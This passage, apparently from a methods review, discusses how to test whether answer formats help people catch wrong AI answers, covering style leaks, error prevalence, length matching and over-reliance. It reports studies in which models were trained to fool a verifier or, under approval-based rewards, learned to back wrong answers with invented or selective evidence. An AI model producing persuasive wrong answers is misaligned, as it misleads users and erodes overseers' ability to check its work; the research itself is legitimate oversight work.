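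The errors became subtler over the rounds. In a problem from an early round, a student has three exams lasting three hours in total. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The model adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. These mistakes are obvious, whereas the solution to the paint problem, from a late round, contains a single division error. GPT-4 also rated short portions of the solutions. By its ratings, the average portion improved over the rounds, while the worst portion of each solution stayed clearly flawed.

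These solutions are meant to fool the small verifier, not people, and contractors in the pilot still judged a fairly high share of them correctly. A model trained directly to fool people might succeed more often, so the false acceptance rate on these solutions is better treated as a lower bound on the worst case.

### When style gives the wrong answers away

Wrong answers that come from a different process than right ones may also differ in length, phrasing or layout. Judges who see enough of them can learn to reject answers based on these differences without checking anything, and the format will appear to work.

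The leak can also create a difference between formats. Suppose judges would catch a share a of the wrong answers by checking, and style independently gives away a share g. Then:

share caught = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − g)

If judges can spot 40% of the wrong answers in prose and 10% in code from style alone, and checking catches half of the rest in both formats, judges will catch 70% in prose and 55% in code. The 15-point advantage for prose comes entirely from the way the researchers made the errors.

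Kirchner and colleagues tested for this kind of leak because it would also have spoiled their verifier's training. They trained a very small classifier to tell the helpful role's solutions from the deceptive role's, using a small dataset with equal numbers of each. They trained a separate classifier for every 400 steps of the large model's training and measured each one's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

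By the end of the first round, the AUC was close to 1, so the two roles had developed styles that even a tiny model could distinguish. In the last round, it stayed close to 0.5. With a different reward, which gave a constant penalty to any solution that did not fit its role, the roles remained easy to tell apart in every round. The researchers suspect that under this reward the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, and that these styles taught the verifier nothing about correctness.

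The classifier must be too small to do the maths. Deceptive solutions are mostly wrong, so a classifier that could do the maths would score well by finding errors, while one that can't has to rely on surface cues. Its failure doesn't prove that there are no such cues, because people may notice some that it misses, such as an oddly confident tone. A designer who compares formats should run the test separately for each one, since a cue that appears in a paragraph may not appear in a diagram.

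A good precaution is to put the right answers through the same process as the wrong ones. For example, if a model rewrites solutions to insert errors, it can also rewrite the right solutions without adding errors, so that signs of rewriting don't show which answers are wrong. Researchers should then check that the rewritten right answers are still right.

### Wrong answers from training on approval

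Wen and colleagues studied wrong answers that fall between natural and adversarial. They trained a model with rewards that imitated human approval, without asking it to deceive, and compared how often people accepted its wrong answers before and after training.

In the reading task, judges had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They could see the passage, which was roughly 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), and the model's choice with an argument for it. In the programming task, they had ten minutes with a problem and a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

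The researchers ran three versions of the training. Two used the reading task, with a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) scoring the answers. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about stories like these, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. The third version used programming. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as two people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

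| Task and source of the reward | Change in share of answers approved | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on story arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed in any version. Judges did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three versions, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

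In both versions, judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the reading task, rather than just becoming readier to accept answers. If about half the answers were wrong both before and after training, the changes in approval and error rates imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 percentage points in the first version, while acceptance of right answers fell by about 10. In the second version, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 17 points and acceptance of right answers by about 2.

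On the reading task, the trained model more often supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence that people found convincing, and it no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges leaned towards testing them instead of reading them. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote.

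A control experiment suggests that the reward was responsible. When the researchers rewarded the model for actually correct answers instead, its accuracy rose and false acceptance increased much less.

#### Counting only the questions that both models got wrong

The false acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without that restriction, the rates could rise even if the answers became no more convincing. Suppose the untrained model makes 50 mistakes that are easy to spot, of which judges accept 20%, and 50 that are hard to spot, of which they accept 60%. Its false acceptance rate is 40%. If training corrects all the easy mistakes and leaves the other answers unchanged, the rate rises to 60%. On the 50 questions that the model got wrong both times, the rate stays at 60%.

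The restriction works particularly well for the reading task. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that is wrong both times has picked the same wrong answer, and only its argument differs. In programming, two wrong programs can fail in different ways. In one example, the earlier program failed every official test and the later one passed 27% of them, so the later one was harder to catch partly because it was closer to correct.

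Wen and colleagues also chose their sample to suit the comparison. Of the 250 questions per version, the model answered 100 correctly both before and after training, 100 incorrectly both times, and 50 correctly only once. The false acceptance rates therefore depend on about 100 questions. If one judge rated each answer, the standard error is about 7 points for both the 24-point rise in the first version and the 18-point rise in programming, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Because the sample was restricted, the rates don't cover all the trained model's errors, and estimating how often users would be misled also requires the unrestricted rate.

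#### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted their critique of the experiment in December 2025 and published it in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They discovered the cut-off stories after noticing that their retrained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The reward model did not see the story either, so the model could do no better than guess and then argue well for its guess. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about 35% of the prompts. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

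Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They restored the full stories, used a newer model, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. The model then became more accurate with training, and they found no sign that it was gaming its reward. When they cut the stories off again but kept the other changes, they still didn't see the reward rise while accuracy fell.

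Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check every answer against a long story, so a reward model that does not see the story imitates a real weakness of human supervision. They never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and they noted that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. But the original paper presents its training as a standard procedure and does not mention the missing text.

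Someone comparing formats can still use such a model as a source of wrong answers, provided they describe it accurately, as a model that usually could not know the answer and had learned to sound right. If the model that the judges saw also nearly always chose the same letter, it made mistakes on easy and hard questions alike, unlike a competent model. Judges might then do worse on natural errors, or they might do better because the arguments for those errors are less polished.

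Wen and colleagues also tested an earlier detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect (an AUC of 0.993) at identifying flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. A format could likewise help people catch deliberate flaws but not flaws that arise in other ways.

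### How many wrong answers to include

Changing the share of wrong answers changes accuracy arithmetically, and it can also change how people judge. People who rarely see an error tend to stop expecting one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs in tasks such as searching luggage X-rays for weapons.

Signal detection theory predicts how large the effect is if judges adapt fully to the share of wrong answers. The table assumes that d′ is 2, that false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, and that judges always use the threshold that makes their judgements most accurate. The last column gives the total number of judgements, counting both right and wrong answers, that a study needs to measure the false acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points.

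| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 400 |
| 30% | 28% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 54% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 83% | 11,000 |

These judges are equally able in every row and act sensibly, but they miss most errors when errors are rare. Real judges adapt less fully, and some will also pay less attention, which would lower d′ too.

Two studies of face matching fit this pattern. Fysh and Bindemann's students saw few mismatched pairs and came to lean towards answering "same person". In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, 75% of the pairs showed different people, and the volunteers leaned towards "different people" in all three bands. Edakoth and colleagues say this ratio may have caused the lean. The two studies are only loosely comparable because the photographs, judges and time pressure differed, and the students' drift may have had other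 causes.

A study in which half the answers are wrong gives precise estimates from a small sample, but it probably underestimates how many errors people would accept from a product that is usually right. It is a reasonable choice for testing whether one format gives judges a higher d′ than another. Estimating how many errors will get past users requires an error share close to the real one and a sample large enough for that share. A compromise is to test both formats at 50% and at 10% errors, using the same answers, and check whether the difference between the formats changes. A format that draws attention to doubtful steps might keep judges alert when errors are rare, and only the 10% condition could reveal that.

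If researchers tell judges what share of the answers are wrong, instead of teaching it through practice items, they should use the same wording for every format. Otherwise, differences in the results could come from the instructions rather than the format.

*FindTheFlaws* gives some evidence of how such information affects checkers. For the first 149 medical questions, the clinicians did not know that the researchers had chosen questions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them that GPT-4 had only 20% of the answers right. One clinician, who worked through the whole set, agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the earlier questions and 57.6% of the later ones (p = 0.037). This clinician's agreement with the official key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. Nine other clinicians, who divided the questions among themselves, agreed with GPT-4 on about 54% both before and after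 being told.

The researchers did not assign the warning at random, so practice or easier questions may account for the one clinician's change. Even after the warning, agreement stayed high. If GPT-4 was right on 20% of the later questions, a clinician who agreed with it on 57.6% must have accepted at least 47% of the answers that the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong about some of them. Still, telling judges how often the answers are wrong does not seem to help much when they find a wrong answer convincing, which makes it a weak remedy for errors that have already passed a filter.

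## Keeping length and information equal across formats

A test can show the same judges the same wrong answers in two formats and still be an unfair comparison, because changing the format usually changes the text too. Suppose a model turns the flawed solution to the paint problem, which buys four gallons instead of three, into a table and adds a row showing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet. Judges will probably catch the error more often in the table than in the original paragraph. But the extra row may account for the whole difference, and adding the same fact to the paragraph might have helped judges just as much.

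Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987) compares diagrams and sentences that are informationally equivalent, meaning that a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. Equivalent versions can still take different amounts of work to use, because a diagram often shows things that a reader of sentences would have to infer. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) compares this to storing the same data in a computer in several ways, each suited to a different kind of processing.

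By that definition, the extra row in the paint table adds no information, because any reader could multiply 400 by 3. But it saves the reader that step, which a sentence could also do. A comparison of layouts therefore needs a stricter rule, that every fact and intermediate result in one version should also appear in the other.

Studies of teaching have had the same problem. Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed studies of whether animated graphics teach better than still ones. Where animation seemed to teach better, it generally contained more information or let students interact with it. In a study of the circulatory system, only the animated diagrams of the heart showed the blood's pathways. In another study, students learned Pythagoras's theorem from a still picture, an animation in separate steps or a continuous animation. The continuous version did best,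 but it was the only one that showed the movements between the steps.

Some studies also gave the groups different tasks. Students who watched an animation of a machine and predicted what it would do learned more than students who did neither. Later studies by the same researchers found no benefit from animation alone.

### One text in every format

The most direct way to keep length and information equal is to write the content in one file and have software produce every format from it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* used a single tagged file for four formats, but the interactive versions include a summary of the problem that the plain text lacks.

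*HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", comes closer to testing format alone. The researchers had models mark the key facts in their solutions, and the interface showed these as coloured highlights. They chose 60 right and 60 wrong solutions to maths and reading questions, then removed the marks to get plain versions with the same words. Each of 63 students judged ten solutions, all with highlights or all without, with up to two minutes for each.

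| | Plain text | Same text with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per solution | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |

Length and information can't explain these differences, because only the highlights changed. If the students were split evenly between the versions, the 17-point rise in false acceptance is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point rise in acceptance of right answers is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

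The paper argues that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. At these rates, highlights would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 25% of the answers are wrong and the 6-point gain is real.

Highlights are an easy case because they can be added without changing the text. A program has to name every quantity, while a paragraph can leave some vague, so the designer should write both from a shared file of facts, which requires deciding what each version will state. Someone who has not seen the file can then list the facts in each finished version and compare the lists to find where the versions differ.

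### Six formats from six prompts

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats that were not generated from a shared file. They had GPT-5 solve each problem with six different prompting methods and showed 50 students the results. One method asked only for the answer, and another asked the model to think step by step. A third sampled several attempts and took the majority answer. The other three had the model plan before solving, split the problem into smaller ones, or follow a template from earlier solutions.

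These prompts change more than the layout. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may also cause differences in length, wording and detail, so the study compares six combinations of layout and these other features.

They did control for correctness by keeping a problem only if all six prompts led to the correct answer, and 27 of 140 problems (19%) passed. A rule like this discards most problems even when every prompt works fairly well. If each prompt independently solved 76% of the problems, only 19% would pass. GPT-5 can solve the remaining problems with any of the six prompts, so the study can't show which format helps with harder ones. Having a second model rewrite finished solutions, as Kim and Lee did, would keep the answers the same without discarding most of the problems.

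The researchers planted errors in some of the solutions and asked the students to name the faulty step. The paper's appendix gives the counts behind its percentages.

| Format | Correct solutions flagged as wrong | Error located, among judges who named a step | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Step-by-step text | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
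| Several attempts | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Smaller problems in order | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Template | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Step-by-step text had the fewest false alarms (2 of 26 judgements), but the worst format had only three more (5 of 24). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.24 for this difference. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 110 correct solutions per format. The paper also counts "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, so some of these judges were undecided.

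The result for locating errors is stronger. Judges located the error in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step text and 12 of 21 with the planned format (p ≈ 0.004). These figures leave out judges who missed the error or couldn't name a step. With every flawed solution included, the figures are 21 of 24 and 12 of 24 (p ≈ 0.01). The lead of step-by-step text over smaller problems in order, 21 of 24 against 19 of 26, could be chance (p ≈ 0.3).

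Even the stronger result doesn't show that the layout made the errors easier to locate. The six versions of a problem had different texts, so the researchers had to plant the error in a different sentence each time, and some of those errors may have been easier to spot. The number of steps also affects how often judges find the error, because a random guess is right a third of the time in a three-step solution and a sixth of the time in a six-step one.

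Student judges noticed that a solution contained an error about equally often in every format. They flagged 92–96% of the flawed solutions in each, and step-by-step text had the lowest share, 22 of 24. These high rates may be due to the design, because each judge saw the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. A judge could work out the answer from one version and then spot a version that disagreed with it. Random order spreads this advantage across the formats, but giving each judge only one version of a problem would remove it.

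Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer planned and decomposed formats although step-by-step text supports checking better. That mismatch may be real, but the students' votes are weak evidence for it. Thirteen students chose the planned format as most helpful, and 11 chose step-by-step text. Planning and decomposition together got 24 votes, partly because they were two options. The answers also varied with the question. Sixteen students, more than for any other format, said step-by-step text made errors easiest to detect, while the decomposed format led on locating errors and on critical evaluation.

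### Matching length

Long answers suffer under a fixed time limit, but length can affect judgement without one. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers changed the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long thirds. These are the estimates from their statistical model, with 95% intervals:

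| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right answers accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The paper suggests that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot". Judges rejected more wrong answers when they were medium-length than when they were short, by about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent. They also rejected more medium-length wrong answers than long ones, but the evidence is weaker, at about 1.8 standard errors.

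The larger problem is that each question came in only one length, so the statistical model can't reliably separate the effect of length from a question's difficulty, even though it allows for some questions being harder than others. With seven wrong answers in three groups, at least one group had no more than two, so one or two questions with an obvious error could have produced the peak in the middle.

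The type of error also limits the result. Every wrong answer contradicted its own reasoning in the last line, and some participants noticed the switch. An error in the middle of the reasoning might produce a different pattern.

Writing every answer at three lengths would solve the main problem. Friedman and colleagues suggest versions of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information. The researchers could then divide the judges into three groups. Each judge would see every question once, with five questions at each length, and every question would appear at all three lengths across the groups. Differences in difficulty between questions would cancel out.

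If a study compares a 50-word version of an answer with a 150-word version, the designer has to decide whether the extra words repeat the same content or add intermediate steps. The first design tests the effect of wordiness and the second tests the effect of detail, so a result from one doesn't show what the other would find.

Letting the lengths vary and adding word count to the regression works only if the formats overlap in length. If every table has 40–60 words and every paragraph has 100–150, estimating how a 100-word table would perform requires extrapolation. And if tables help because they are short, adjusting for length removes a real benefit of the table from the estimate.

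Right and wrong answers also need similar lengths within each format. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that, on a set of competition maths problems, wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens and right ones under 3,000. Harder questions may lead to both long answers and mistakes, but judges can still use length to guess which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects a model's false statements as well as more elaborate methods do.

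Length can therefore reveal wrong answers, just as style can. A format that condenses every answer to five lines removes this cue, so its answers will seem harder to check even if the reasoning is just as clear. Researchers can look for this before the study by running the test for style cues on length alone.

### Comparing every format with the bare answer

Equal length and information make formats comparable with each other, but all of them could still be useless or harmful. Detecting that requires a condition in which people get no help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had people judge factual claims with no help, with retrieved passages or with an explanation by ChatGPT. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it judged the claim correctly 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those with passages and 49% for those with no help.

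A comparison between only the passages and the explanations would show a 19-point gap in accuracy but not what caused it. Compared with the group without help, the wrong explanations lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the passages raised it by only 5. Accuracy varied between people by about 25 points (one standard deviation), so the 5-point gain may be due to chance.

The equivalent control for AI answers is the answer-only condition. Zhu and colleagues build it into a single score, v_bal, short for balanced verifiability. It sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the judge got it right from the answer alone. For each group, the researchers calculate the share of verdicts that are correct once the judge sees the justification. The score is the plain average:

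v_bal = ¼ × (A + B + C + D)

- A: wrong answers that the judge had accepted without the justification
- B: wrong answers that the judge had rejected without it
- C: right answers that the judge had rejected without it
- D: right answers that the judge had accepted without it

As in balanced accuracy, the equal weights stop a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. This table shows the four shares when models judge a small model's solutions to school maths problems. The columns compare the original justifications, a version in simpler language, and a version rewritten to point out doubts that arose from comparing several attempts at the same problem.

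| | Original | Simpler wording | With doubts from other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| v_bal | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The breakdown by group is more useful than the average because it shows that most of the harm from simpler wording was in group A, where judges needed help to catch an error, and that the added doubts also helped most there.

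A judge who accepts everything scores 0.5, with A and B at 0 and C and D at 1. A judge who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict also scores 0.5, even if right 84% of the time. So 0.5 looks like the natural score for a useless justification.

But real judges are inconsistent. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on every answer, independently each time, all four shares are 0.80, and v_bal is 0.80 although the justification did nothing. A score above 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a justification helped. It is safer to compare two versions of the justification, with the same judges and the same four groups, as in the table. Alternatively, researchers can have judges give a second verdict on the bare answer and use that score as the baseline.

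Half of v_bal also depends on the wrong answers, and strong models give few of them. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Zhu and colleagues tested, got 98.5% of its competition maths problems right, so half its v_bal score depends on the remaining 1.5%, and some of those may be marked wrong only because of errors in the answer key. They report that more accurate models tend to have lower v_bal scores, but the scores for the strongest models are the least certain.

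They also varied length by choosing the shortest or longest of five answers to the same question. With one model judge, choosing the shortest lowered v_bal by 0.10 for one answering model on competition maths and raised it by 0.05 for another. Choosing the longest had no consistent effect either.

All the v_bal results come from model judges. In the human study, each student saw a problem in only one condition, so the results are plain accuracies. These hardly differed with and without the justification. Zhu and colleagues used the students mainly to check the model judges. In the set-ups they went on to use, Cohen's kappa between students and models was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high agreement, but people and models could still react quite differently to the same rewriting.

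v_bal could be computed with two sets of human judges. One set would see only the answers, and its majority verdict would sort them into the four groups. The other set would see the justifications and supply the shares.

### Formats that help by adding information

Zhu and colleagues found that rewording justifications did little to help model judges. The cleaner styles lowered v_bal on school maths by up to 0.08. Hedging justifications when the model had low confidence in them typically brought gains below 0.02, and hedging every justification usually worked as well.

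Outside information did raise v_bal. Rewriting that drew on other attempts raised it by 0.02 to 0.08 on both maths sets for each of three answering models. It had no consistent effect on factual questions, perhaps because a model that compares several of its own answers still can't tell which facts are true. For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim, and they added a note to every claim it rejected or could not verify. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 on two sets of factual questions.

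The second method gives judges another model's opinion, and the inline notes may be only one way to deliver it. To test whether the notes' placement matters, a study would need a group that sees the original justification with the same notes in a plain list below it.

Some research finds that wording alone can change verdicts. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studies AI agents whose software tools return results through a formatter that puts them into words. The researchers kept an agent's answer fixed and varied only the formatter's wording. Clear wording reversed model judges' verdicts on what a tool had covered, whether its results were complete and how certain they were. It made little difference to claims about the source of the information, for which the count moved from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

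The clear wording may have helped by supplying facts that the misleading wording left out. As a control, the researchers took 46 false answers that had followed misleading wording and varied both the facts given to the model judges and the question they answered. Changing only the question, from whether the output supported the answer to whether the answer was correct, did not reduce false acceptance. Adding only the missing facts reduced it but did not eliminate it. With both changes, the judges rejected all 46 answers. A study that made only one change would have underestimated how much the two together reduce false acceptance.

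The same crossed design can separate the effect of a layout from the effect of the information that comes with it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that draws an AI's reasoning as linked diagrams and marks the steps that an automatic checker considers wrong. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. No group used plain text, so the ratings can't support the paper's claim that the tool helps more than plain text. They also can't separate the effect of the diagrams from that of the marks. The checker found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong, so users had to dismiss many false alarms.

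Four groups of judges could settle the question. The rates in this table are invented:

| Wrong answers accepted | No marks | Marks on suspect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45% | 25% |
| Diagram | 43% | 22% |

The full tool beats plain text by 23 points. Marks in plain text provide 20 of them, and the diagram alone provides 2, so the designer could drop the diagram and lose very little.

Equalising the information is the wrong choice when a format's advantage is the extra information it gives judges. Judges can run their own test cases on a program, as they did in the study by Wen and colleagues, but not on a paragraph. If researchers forbid judges to run the program so that it matches the paragraph, they remove its main advantage. The problem is milder with Larkin and Simon's diagrams. If a diagram helps because it spells out what the sentences leave implicit, adding all of that to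 the sentences makes the comparison fair but may remove the diagram's advantage.

The right control therefore depends on the claim. A company choosing between two finished products should compare them as customers will see them, including their differences in length and content. A researcher who claims that tables or diagrams are easier to check needs a plain-text version with the same information. If the budget allows only one extra group, the company would learn more from an answer-only condition, which shows whether the support is worth displaying, and the researcher from the plain-text version.

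## Testing whether a format only makes people agree more

A format can help people judge answers more accurately than they would with the bare answer, without making the answers easier to check. Supporting material tends to make both right and wrong answers look well founded, so people accept more of both. If the AI is usually right, accepting more answers raises their accuracy. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read the AI explanations accepted more right answers than people who read the full article, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

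### How agreement turns into accuracy

Suppose a judge answers a question and then sees the AI's answer. Whenever the two differ, the judge switches to the AI's answer a share s of the time, with no idea which is right. If the judge alone is right on a share h of the questions and the AI on a share m, then:

final accuracy = h + s × (m − h)

Switching to the AI's answer gains a point on questions where only the AI was right and loses one where only the judge was right. The share of questions in the first group minus the share in the second is always m − h, the AI's accuracy minus the judge's. If the judge is 60% accurate and the AI 95%, a format that raises the switching rate s from 40% to 60% adds 7 points, although the judge still switches without regard to whether the AI is right. If both are 80% accurate, the same format adds nothing.

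*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists eight tasks from earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy. In all eight, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one task, which used fake hotel reviews, people's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 74.6% with help from an AI that was 87.0% accurate. By the formula, they would have scored the same by switching to the AI's answer in a random 65% of disagreements. They may have chosen more carefully when to switch, but their accuracy doesn't show it.

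Fok and Weld conclude from such cases that if explanations work by persuading people to trust a much better AI, those people are hardly overseeing it. They add that letting the AI decide alone would then be more accurate.

### An AI no better than its judges

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. To remove the AI's advantage, they chose items so that it was 84% accurate on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions, close to what unaided people had scored in pilots. On the reviews, people could earn an extra bonus only by getting more than 90% right, so copying the AI every time would not earn it.

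The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was a set of highlighted words, and for the LSAT, it was a short written argument. About 100 people completed each version.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the interface also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. In all three tasks, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the AI's answer and confidence score.

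On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but averaging hid these opposite effects. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a one-point gain in accuracy on those cancels a loss of about five points on the 8 it got wrong. A format can therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged while people accept noticeably more of the AI's errors.

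The book reviews were an exception, with highlights making people about 5 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on these reviews and came to trust it less, since they learned the correct answer after each review.

Matching the AI's accuracy to the judges' is a good way to detect blind agreement, but when the AI is more accurate than the judges, researchers have to score the judges separately on its right and wrong answers.

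### Explanations, passages and links to sources

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared a language model with a search engine in this way. The researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific, 16 for each kind of support, and gave each 20 claims to judge. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool other players. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

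With explanations, people were right 74% of the time and took about 1 minute per claim. With ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, they were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. On those figures, anyone would choose the explanations. Splitting the claims by whether ChatGPT was right gives a different picture:

| Support shown | Judges correct when ChatGPT was right | Judges correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
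|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Compared with the passages, the explanation gains 8 points when ChatGPT is right and loses 19 when it is wrong. It is therefore ahead overall only if ChatGPT is wrong on fewer than about 30% of the claims. (With 16 people per group, that threshold is rough.)

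Adding the explanation to the passages didn't significantly change accuracy, and it saved no time. People who saw both and caught a wrong explanation mostly relied on the passages.

A larger experiment separated explanations from sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight yes-or-no or two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with three clickable links, in every combination. These are the shares of answers that people agreed with:

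| Support shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations mostly made people agree more, whether the answer was right or wrong. Averaged over answers with and without sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7. If we treat the judgements as independent, these increases are 3.6 and 2.8 standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising acceptance of right answers by about 4 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by about 8.

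People clicked a link in about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 cases that had them, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because those who clicked were more careful. The links also came from a search tool and were mostly accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong. Links that supported the wrong answer might have made people more likely to accept it.

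Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes" but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictory group had only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

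### Recording the judge's own answer first

When Theta gave no support for its answers, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. Some participants probably already believed the wrong answer. Without knowing what participants would have answered before seeing Theta's response, we can't tell how many changed their minds because of it.

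An answer-first design records the judge's own answer, shows the AI's, and then lets the judge change theirs. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 50 of them, the judge had already chosen the same wrong answer and keeps it. On the other 50, the judge is right at first but switches to the AI's answer on 20. The false acceptance rate is 70%, but the AI misled the judge on 20 questions, or 40% of the 50 the judge first got right.

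Kim and colleagues would count all 70 acceptances as over-reliance. If the term covers only errors that the judge could have caught, the 20 switches are the clearest cases, though the judge might have caught some of the other 50 with more effort.

A format that only makes people agree more will increase switching to right and wrong AI answers by similar amounts. For example, if switching rises from 40% to 60% when the AI is right and from 30% to 50% when it is wrong, the format has done little or nothing to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If switching to wrong answers instead falls to 20%, people are using the format to tell them apart.

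The design has costs:

- Few trials test the judge's resistance to bad advice. If the AI is wrong on 10% of the questions and the judge would have been right on 60% of those, only 6 trials in 100 qualify. Estimating the switching rate to within 10 points takes about 1,600 judgements.
- A judge who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and giving up a lucky guess is no failure. Asking for a probability instead of a bare answer helps to separate guesses from knowledge.
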